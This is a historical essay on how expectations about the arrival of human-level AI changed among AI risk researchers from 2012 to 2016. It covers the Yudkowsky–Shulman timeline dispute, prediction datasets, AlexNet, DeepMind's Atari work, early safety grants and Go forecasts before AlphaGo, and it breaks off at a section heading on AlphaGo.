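# How the deep learning surge after 2012 shortened AI risk timelines and reshaped safety research

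## AI risk research and its expectations in 2012 and 2013

AI risk research is the study of how very capable artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how people can prevent one. In 2012 it was a small field with few ties to mainstream computer science. Over the next eight years, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error on data, produced striking results in image recognition, the board game Go and language. Many people in the field came to expect human-level AI sooner than before, and to expect it to resemble the learning systems already in use. Their research also shifted from mathematics about ideal reasoning machines toward experiments on actual systems.

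How far shorter timelines explain the changes in safety research depends on what people expected before, and their expectations differed. In early 2013, two of the people closest to the centre of the field had timeline estimates about 45 years apart, and one of them had only just learned of the difference.

### What a timeline records

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when a stated level of AI will first exist. People usually quote only a few points on it, such as the date by which they give that level of AI a 10 per cent chance of existing, or the median date, by which they give it a 50 per cent chance. Two people can give the same 10 per cent date but median dates that are decades apart.

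Suppose that in 2013 Ruth and Tom both give human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025, or a little under 1 per cent a year. Tom expects the yearly chance to stay the same until someone succeeds, so his median arrival date is about 2092. Ruth expects cheap hardware to let many more groups try after 2025, so she raises the yearly chance to 4 per cent from then on, and her median is about 2040. Their forecasts are the same for any plan that ends by 2025. But for a thirty-year research programme starting in 2013, the chance that AI arrives before the programme finishes is 57 per cent on Ruth's figures and 23 per cent on Tom's.

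A timeline also has to specify the event being predicted. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Muehlhauser, who ran the best-known AI risk organisation from 2011 to 2015, used "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, as most writers in the field did. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term used in surveys for machines that match human workers, though the exact wording differs between surveys. Transformative AI, a term that came into use a few years later, is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition is based on consequences, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities.

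None of these definitions specifies how the machine works. Muehlhauser later defended that choice in a study of timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. He wrote that what machines can do matters more for risks and benefits than how they do it, and that capabilities are probably easier to forecast because economic incentives are tied more strongly to them than to any one technical solution. But a forecaster using such a definition can keep the same median date for ten years while completely changing their mind about what kind of machine will arrive. For someone trying to make that machine safe, what kind it is may matter more than when it arrives.

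### Theory before machines

Most of the people who thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe worked at or around two organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, after the 2012 meeting and changed its name to MIRI. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the debate between the two groups, and with outsiders, took place on the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy later became a third centre.

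MIRI planned to work out the theory of a safe AI, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, before anyone built a dangerous one. Its researchers called this strategy differential intellectual progress, meaning that knowledge about making AI safe should advance faster than knowledge about making AI powerful. Slowing AI research could in principle serve the same goal, but a small non-profit had little influence over universities and companies. MIRI chose to advance safety research, which a handful of mathematicians could start at once. A typical event was the workshop Muehlhauser announced for July 2013, the third in a series, on a problem in mathematical logic called the "Löbian obstacle". The problem is that an AI that acts only on what it can prove struggles to justify trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules. Problems of this sort later formed part of MIRI's agent foundations agenda.

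Such a plan needed time, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the main reasons. He believed human values to be complex and fragile, so that a design that captured most of them would not produce a mostly good result. He compared this to a telephone number, where dialling nine-tenths of the digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar. He wrote that getting over the threshold for a good result involved "great (though finite) difficulty". Researchers also had to solve the problem before an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The more each improvement helped with the next, the less time there would be to work on safety once the process had begun, so they could not fix the theory afterwards. The field also had few researchers, was only holding its third workshop, and was still deciding which problems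 to pose, so decades seem a reasonable allowance.

Some people who took the danger seriously doubted that researchers could work out how to make AGI safe before they understood how it would work. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer that this was a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level system would work, so he did not see how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying already, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be very shaky. His objection would apply even with a century of warning if that understanding came only once the machines existed.

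### 2035 against 2080

In 2013, while drafting his report on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky wrote that his median estimate was about 2035 and that Carl Shulman, a researcher closely associated with MIRI, had a median of about 2080. He added that both of them had very broad ranges of uncertainty, but that the gap between their medians was too large to ignore.

Most of their reasoning survives in the comments under ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013), a January LessWrong post about a young woman whom a cryonics company had just preserved. One commenter cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a technological "singularity" in 2045. Shulman objected to the date, and another reader asked for his own. He replied that his median for "loosely human-level AI" was near the end of the century. He meant the point when it would be technically feasible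 to build AI that could do almost anything a human can, assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress first. He called the estimate neither stable nor solid, and said he would revise it a lot on hearing from people with good track records in technological forecasting. Yudkowsky later asked him in person for the actual median, and Shulman averaged his last several predictions to get 2083.

Shulman argued from rates of progress. Throughout the sixty or more years of AI research, computing had been getting cheaper along the lines of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Progress in AI therefore reflected a hardware boom as well as better software, and he expected the boom to slow dramatically during the century. He had also looked at software improvement curves for games, speech, vision and navigation. Big innovations did not seem to be coming much faster than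 before, and extending the curves suggested that machines would take decades to match people even at many tasks that fell well short of general intelligence.

He also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in twenty years. Most answered 10 per cent or less, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. At a steady pace, that leaves about two centuries to go. Shulman did not go that far. He asked whether the field was even halfway there. If it was, another sixty years of progress at the same rate would bring it to human ability in 2073.

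Fallenstein and Mennen reached a similar conclusion that year while assuming almost nothing about AI. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, they modelled the wait for a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, and got a median of about 60 years. In the simplest version of this distribution, after 60 years without success, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years is 60/(60 + *s*). That chance is one half when *s* is 60 and nine-tenths when *s* is a little under 7, so a person with this timeline would have had a median in the 2070s and a 10 per cent chance of success by around 2020.

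Yudkowsky found Shulman's estimate "enormously optimistic". He thought he would have to revise a great many beliefs if he learned that AGI had arrived in 2120 with no great catastrophe before then. He would conclude that Moore's law had almost completely halted within 10 or 20 years of 2013, that academic AI had stagnated, and that the kind of machine-learning methods stock traders were pushing hard had levelled off, stayed secret or never generalised. Forecasts about nanotechnology, biotechnology and uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software) would also have to be badly wrong.

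Shulman answered that he already expected some of these things. In his view, chip features would reach the size of atoms roughly when Yudkowsky had said, and the trend might naturally falter there. Genetic enhancement of researchers might take 10 to 20 years to develop and another 10 to spread, and the enhanced children would need 20 more to reach their productive prime, so most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century. Even Anders Sandberg, the uploading expert Yudkowsky had cited, had run a simulation whose dates centred on about 2075.

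The wording may explain some of the gap, since Yudkowsky was estimating when an intelligence explosion would occur and Shulman when human-level AI would arrive. But Yudkowsky expected the explosion to come either before human-level AI or soon after it, so this cannot account for much of the 45 years. Judging by the exchange, Shulman's case in 2013 was better supported but also easier to undermine, because he had named the curves he was relying on. A sharp speedup in vision, speech or games would visibly weaken a main reason for his late date. Yudkowsky never derived 2035 from anything comparable. When a reader of his draft asked for the calculation, he replied that he might remove the dates and say only that he and Shulman were 45 years apart. He thought trying to time the intelligence explosion was in many ways a distraction, though he granted that the probability distribution was important.

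The disagreement mattered to his own plans, at least, because it affected whether he should do the mathematics now or train the people who would do it later. He told Shulman that if he believed in a median near 2100, he would spend nearly all his current time and funding trying to launch the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. He would also write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might still work on Friendly AI, but mostly with his successors in mind.

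Another commenter, JoshuaFox, was puzzled that MIRI's core researchers had not compared notes and agreed on a single distribution long ago. He was alluding to the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky said that 2083 was outside the range he thought they shared. Shulman replied that they had discussed timelines to this effect the year before.

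### The record of AI predictions

In May 2013, a *Mother Jones* columnist predicted that machines would be as smart as humans in 2040, and several other commentators roughly agreed. That same week, Muehlhauser published MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will take less than 30 years, or that it will take more than a hundred. He argued that surveys probably oversampled optimists, and that hardware trends were a poor guide because software looked like the bottleneck and tended to advance in jumps that were hard to measure. He added that the end of Moore's law, a social collapse or a change in incentives could each shift the date substantially.

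This was also a timeline, but a very wide one. It ruled out certainty in either direction and was consistent with Yudkowsky's median, Shulman's median, and the 2012 and 2013 polls of AI experts, whose medians mostly fell between 2040 and 2050. It did not specify how much probability to assign to the next 30 years, which someone choosing between research now and recruitment now would have wanted to know.

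Recent research supported Muehlhauser's caution. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the source gave a range. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. Dates 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made were unusually popular, accounting for 21 of the 62 supposed expert predictions and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data did not support the popular jibe that experts predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions that could be checked, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

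Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect predictions about AI timelines to have a poor record. People become good at judging things when they face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but someone predicting the date of the first human-level AI gets no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind", a large amount of known work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Project managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous open conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. People who argue that AI will arrive once computers match the brain treat the problem as grind, often without showing that it needs no new ideas. MIRI's own theory also depended on insight, so the plan involved two unpredictable dates, when the theory would be ready and when AI would arrive.

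The paper's most quotable finding, that experts predicted no better than anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The analysis had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the values. As a result, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a miscommunication about what the data meant.

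Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession, and Grace published the result. AI Impacts, the research project where she worked, had meanwhile removed duplicates from the same collection and added missing entries. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives medians for the same four groups. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Group | Median date, statements since 2000 | Share predicting AI 10–25 years ahead | Share predicting AI more than 75 years ahead |
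|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The medians come from very small groups (13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining two), so only the large differences deserve attention. Yudkowsky's 2035 is in line with the dates given by AGI researchers. Shulman's date is about three decades later than the median for other AI researchers. He had told Yudkowsky that mainly groups selected for enthusiasm expected AGI before mid-century. These figures only partly support that claim, because the median for other AI researchers was 2051, which means nearly half of those who made public statements also expected AGI before mid-century.

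### Earlier dates

The field's original estimates were for earlier dates. AI Impacts records that Yudkowsky calculated a singularity in 2021 in *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote in 1996. He extrapolated hardware trends until machines could do the research themselves, then assumed they would speed up their own improvement. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, researchers running twice as fast need one year for the next, then six months, then three, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years. In its early years, his institute also meant to help build such a machine, and Timelines Wiki lists a project for a new programming language, Flare, to aid the creation of superhuman AI.

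By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved his predicted date back by about 14 years, but its distance from the present had hardly changed. He placed the event 25 years ahead in 1996 and 22 years ahead in 2013, which is close to the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many predictions.

At the end of 2009, Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His more exact estimate put 2025 as the single most likely year and 2028 as the expected value (the mean of his distribution), with a 90 per cent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He did not consider the outcome safe. Two months earlier, he had ended a talk in London with what he called the Halloween Scenario, set in the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) described as a nightmare in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

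Legg based his forecast partly on a view of how AGI would work. He thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, and he expected supercomputers to pass 10^20 operations a second before 2030. That left the algorithms as the likely obstacle. Neuroscience had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and Legg took this as a strong hint that a workable AGI design could do the same. He thought the cortex was the hard part and did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon. But he guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks", an early form of deep learning, or related methods would be good enough to fill the cortex's role in an AGI.

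Shulman also commented there, questioning whether such a narrow range was justified. He wrote that if most people of similar ability and knowledge would not settle on similar dates, 90 per cent confidence in an 18-year window required a good explanation of why they disagreed. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and hardware growth had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect.

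In a later interview Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates, so his median was unchanged but his 90 per cent date had moved later. At the end of 2011 he said his prediction was again unchanged, and added that within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learnt. JD Supra reported that he still gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023. Legg had expected AGI to come early and to rely on learning before the deep learning surge began, and the surge did not change his median.

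### How much weight the baseline can carry

These records are good enough to test claims about particular people. If Shulman later names a date well before 2080, that is a real change, and readers can ask which of the reasons he gave in 2013 failed. But a later shift of five or ten years by either Shulman or Yudkowsky could be noise, because Shulman got 2083 by averaging several answers and Yudkowsky did not explain how he reached 2035.

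The evidence for what "the risk community" expected is weaker. Nobody had polled it, and the written statements come from people who chose to speak. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* warns that early dates are more likely to reach print and that people who go into AI are probably too optimistic about it, and it estimates this second bias at decades. In the cleaned dataset, surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. A growing field's average timeline can also shorten without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers have shorter timelines than existing members.

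The exchange between Yudkowsky and Shulman also took place after the surge had begun, a few months after the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Neither man mentioned it, although Shulman's list of curves included vision.

There is even less evidence about what kind of AI people expected, though Legg had a definite answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that current approaches to machine intelligence were diverse and incompatible, and he took this as a reason to think that a single project might pull far ahead of the rest. A theory of safe AI that did not depend on any one approach had an obvious appeal for someone who saw the field this way.

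## The ImageNet result of 2012 and the slow first response

In autumn 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep neural network later called AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers soon changed their methods, and technology companies began hiring people who understood the new ones. The risk community, however, hardly revised its published estimates of when human-level AI would arrive.

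### How a deep network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. AlexNet's input was a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its output was 1,000 probabilities, one for each possible label. Eight layers of simple units computed the output from the input. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total to the next layer, or zero if the total is negative.

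The weights start as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. Training then adjusts the weights automatically. The researchers feed in a picture whose label they know, say a leopard, and measure the error. A common measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. Each weight's slope is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

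Backpropagation finds the slopes for all sixty million weights in one backward pass, whereas testing the weights one at a time would be impractical. It starts from the error at the output and uses the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before it. According to MIT Technology Review, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their paper on the technique in 1986, 26 years before AlexNet won.

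In notes from conversations with three machine-learning researchers, Open Philanthropy (2015) compared the procedure to linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points. Extra layers let a network fit far more complicated relationships, but they also let it memorise its training pictures and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and many of the calculations do not depend on one another. Graphics chips can do these in parallel because manufacturers designed them to calculate many pixels of a video game at once. By 2012 an ordinary gaming card was fast enough to train a network that would previously have taken too long.

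### AlexNet and the contest

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Its organisers chose 1,000 categories from a collection of more than 15 million web images, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled. Entrants had about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for checking their progress, and the organisers scored them on another 150,000. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five was correct.

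*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million weights. The first five of its eight layers were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same small filters all over the image, so a pattern learnt in one part could be detected in another. The network was too big for one Nvidia GTX 580 card, which had 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of it on each of two cards. Training took five to six days and went through the images about 90 times in batches of 128, adjusting the weights roughly 840,000 times.

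The adjustment rule was only slightly more elaborate than plain gradient descent. For a weight *w*, with slope *g* averaged over the batch and step size *ε*, it was:

*v* ← 0.9*v* − 0.0005*εw* − *εg*, and then *w* ← *w* + *v*

The first term keeps nine-tenths of the previous movement, which smooths out the noise between batches. The second pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The step size started at 0.01, and the researchers cut it tenfold whenever progress stalled.

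Overfitting was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images. The team trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network sees an example, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present.

The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers. One of the winning team's networks alone got 18.2 per cent, which would still have won by eight points.

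The runner-up's classifiers used image features that vision researchers had designed over many years. AlexNet learnt its own features from the pixels, and its first layer came to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. This made much of the researchers' design work unnecessary. Hand-designed features had also stopped producing gains in the contest, since the 2011 winner's error of 25.8 per cent was about the same as the 2012 runner-up's. The winning error fell to 11.2 per cent in 2013, 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.6 per cent in 2015, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016). In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus, a critic of the approach, credited papers such as AlexNet's with reigniting the field.

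Two remarks in the AlexNet paper had different implications for AI timelines. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could get better results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. But they also wrote that their networks were still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

### Was machine learning speeding up?

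At least one person close to the work saw its importance at once. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee discussed another large network, which Google researchers had trained to find features in images. The employee concluded that computation had become the main limit on machine learning for the first time in at least twenty years. Muehlhauser discounted hardware trends in his 2013 essay because software looked like the bottleneck. If more computation now produced better software, those trends deserved more weight in forecasts.

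The psychologist Gary Marcus argued for restraint in *The New Yorker* on 25 November 2012, in an article he quoted again in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). He thought deep learning was important and useful, but only part of what an intelligent machine would need. It had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences or use knowledge about what objects are for. He also expected it to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". The most powerful systems, he wrote, combined deep learning with other techniques such as Bayesian statistics and deductive reasoning.

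Marcus's list of missing abilities was a fair description of the networks of 2012. Whether it supported a late date depended on whether those abilities would need separate inventions or would appear as networks grew, which nobody could yet test. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Marcus predicted that insight was still needed, while the optimists expected grind to be enough. Language models later learnt much of what was on his list from text alone.

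The risk community knew about the trend. In the January 2013 thread where Yudkowsky and Shulman compared dates, one commenter agreed that machine learning had been "on a roll", but wanted to see how much this showed up in performance statistics for particular tasks. ImageNet was about to provide several years of such data. Most of the statistics already available showed gradual change. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), written for MIRI, found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly over the years.

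Yudkowsky also saw no sudden effect of AI on the economy. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, from 2013, he argued that AI could not explain high unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, because automation had advanced at a fairly steady pace. The main contribution of true AI algorithms he could think of was computer vision, which let machines automate more tasks. He was unsure whether self-driving cars would arrive within ten years.

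By his own theory, though, slow automation was weak evidence for a late date, because he expected the intelligence explosion to come before moderately capable systems had spread through the economy. Someone who believed this would expect little warning from commercial products and would have little reason to change their median date when one improved.

Hanson's informal survey, which Shulman had cited, became the closest thing to a running record of whether researchers thought progress was accelerating. Hanson first asked colleagues about progress towards human ability at a conference in summer 2012, before the AlexNet result, and kept adding answers to *AI Progress Estimate* until 2017. The table gives the answers that included a view on the rate of progress.

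| Date | Respondent and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2012 | Hanson and colleagues, probabilistic AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| October 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| December 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
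| September 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| January 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| July 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| April 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| July 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |

None of the people asked in 2012 reported acceleration, but four of the six asked later did. Three of those four placed its start between about 2011 and 2013. These were chance conversations with different people in different fields, so they cannot establish a trend. But they suggest how a real speedup could go unnoticed for a few years, since the people who dated it to the time of AlexNet were speaking in 2015 and 2016. Even then, none of the four thought their field had come more than a tenth of the way.

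### Atari, Google and *Superintelligence*

In December 2013 Legg's company, DeepMind, described a program that learnt to play seven Atari 2600 video games. It received only the screen image, the score and the set of possible moves. A convolutional network took the last few frames as input and estimated the total future points expected after each possible move.

This program had no labelled examples, so DeepMind had to get the error signal from the game. After each move, the program compared its estimate of the move's value with the points it had just won plus a slightly discounted estimate of the best it could do from the new screen. Suppose it valued a move at 8, the move won 1 point, and the best estimate for the next screen was 10. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, so gradient descent raises the estimate slightly. Over millions of frames, the estimates came to reflect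 rewards that arrived long after the moves that earned them. The program beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a skilled human player on three. In February 2015, DeepMind published results for 49 games with a single design.

This combination of reinforcement learning and a deep network was close to the design Legg had sketched in 2009. The Atari agent chose actions in pursuit of a reward, which made it a better guide than AlexNet to what kind of machine AGI might be. Safety researchers had been writing about such agents for years without a learning system to examine.

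Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status*, slides from about that time, put the price at more than $400 million and reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. It also reported that he gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years. The implied median of about 2029 is within a year or so of Legg's long-standing estimate, so it does not show that recent results had changed anyone's mind at the company.

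The institute, a new non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology, did not adopt its own date for AGI and called the timeline "wildly uncertain" in its slides. Its concern was that money was pouring into AI and safety research was not keeping up. Someone could share that concern whether their median estimate for AGI was 2030 or 2080.

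Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, made the danger of advanced AI a subject for newspapers and chief executives. Bostrom was cautious about dates. AI Impacts quotes him giving human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He also thought the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late dates. In a passage that a reader quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he thought a 10 per cent chance that such a machine would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was too low.

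### Puerto Rico and the first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and people from the risk community. The institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which thousands of people later signed. The letter described AI research as progressing steadily and recommended work on making systems do what people want, but gave no date for human-level AI. The accompanying list of research topics included driverless cars, autonomous weapons, verification, security and the long-term control of very capable systems.

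Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. In July 2015 the institute announced its first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy contributed part of the money. Several teams would study how a machine could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Others would work on systems that explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI, or on human control over weapons. MIRI received a grant for its theoretical work, and Oxford and Cambridge received one for a joint centre on AI policy. Many of the projects would have made sense even if AGI were a century away.

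The institute also polled the AI researchers at the conference on when human-level AI would arrive. The median answer was 2045, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years or more. These answers were similar to those in the polls of 2012 and 2013, so they are not evidence that the organisers had gathered people whose timelines had recently shortened, or that the meeting had shortened them.

The change in 2015 is better explained by the subject becoming respectable, which let researchers join in without revising their forecasts. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) described this process at the institute's next big meeting. Well-known researchers, including public sceptics of superintelligence, heard other prestigious people call for an end to the taboo on safety research and heard the audience applaud. Grant-holders talked about their funding.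 The post jokingly described the conference as creating common knowledge of an agreement whether or not the agreement existed.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) says that the book and the deep learning revolution together drew talent and funding to the field. It adds that deep learning encouraged experiments by giving people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Both effects could occur without an earlier median forecast for advanced AI, because visible progress can make a risk easier to take seriously and to study.

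### Muehlhauser's review of October 2015

Luke Muehlhauser offers the best direct comparison, because he published his views on timelines in May 2013 and again in October 2015. In between, he left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how seriously to take the risk. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) first defined HLMI more precisely, as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

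His answer to the question in the title was "Very little." His 70 per cent confidence interval for the wait was 10 to 120 years, and he said that on another day he might have given 15 to 90 or 10 to 150. In 2013 he had said that nobody should be confident that the wait would be under 30 years or over 100. The two statements are compatible, and three years of falling error rates on ImageNet had no visible effect on the later one.

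The lower end of the interval is hard to interpret. If he split the remaining 30 per cent evenly between the two sides, he was giving HLMI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2025. Yet in the same review he confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years. He may have put most of the remainder on the late side, or he may not have thought about it very precisely. He used video games to illustrate how one might reason about the near term. Because the most general AI system of the day could not yet master the whole Atari 2600 library, he thought human-level play on every PlayStation 3 game was probably at least 15 years off.

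Muehlhauser did notice the boom. In 2013 he had listed "a tipping point in development incentives" among the events that could upset any forecast, and he now wrote that this shift had arguably been under way at the time. He cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had since the field began. The open letter from Puerto Rico explained that once a technology earns money, even small improvements are worth paying for and attract further investment, so the boom might continue.

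He also had an idea of why such facts changed so few people's timelines. In conversation he had sometimes persuaded people that they were extrapolating badly, for example by ignoring how little money AI had received for most of its history, but their overall estimates rarely shifted. He suspected that people's timelines had little to do with the arguments they gave for them, and admitted that this might be true of his own. If he was right, the slow response to AlexNet is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

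Some people did extrapolate from the new results. In May 2016, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* used recent progress in deep learning to argue for a reasonably high probability of human-level AI within 5 to 10 years. The first version of Muehlhauser's (2015) review did not mention deep learning. He added a remark when he revised the section on hardware in April 2016, a month after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. He noted that deep learning owed its success to particular algorithms running on graphics chips, and asked how much of the credit should go to hardware and how much to software.

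## AlphaGo in 2016 and the dispute over what it showed

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Some computer Go experts had not expected such a win until the 2020s. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success as a sign that little time might remain before human-level AI. His critics thought the result was less sudden than it looked, or that a board game was a poor guide to broader progress in AI.

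### Forecasts for Go before 2016

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2014 the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs and needed a head start of free stones against top professionals.

That spring the journalist Alan Levinovitz watched Rémi Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, at an annual computer Go tournament whose finalists play a human master. His report appeared in *Wired* on 12 May (American Go E-Journal, 2014). Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

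Two months later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and that if this rate continued, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade." He was extrapolating from the progress of small teams with modest computers.

Other people gave earlier dates. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected several in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. At about the same time, game AI experts at one gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

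DeepMind's paper described a win over a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. To support this, it cited works from 2000 and 2002 and an article by Levinovitz. A prediction made in 2000 or 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away would have been correct, so the only recent support was an offhand remark by Coulom in Levinovitz's article.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

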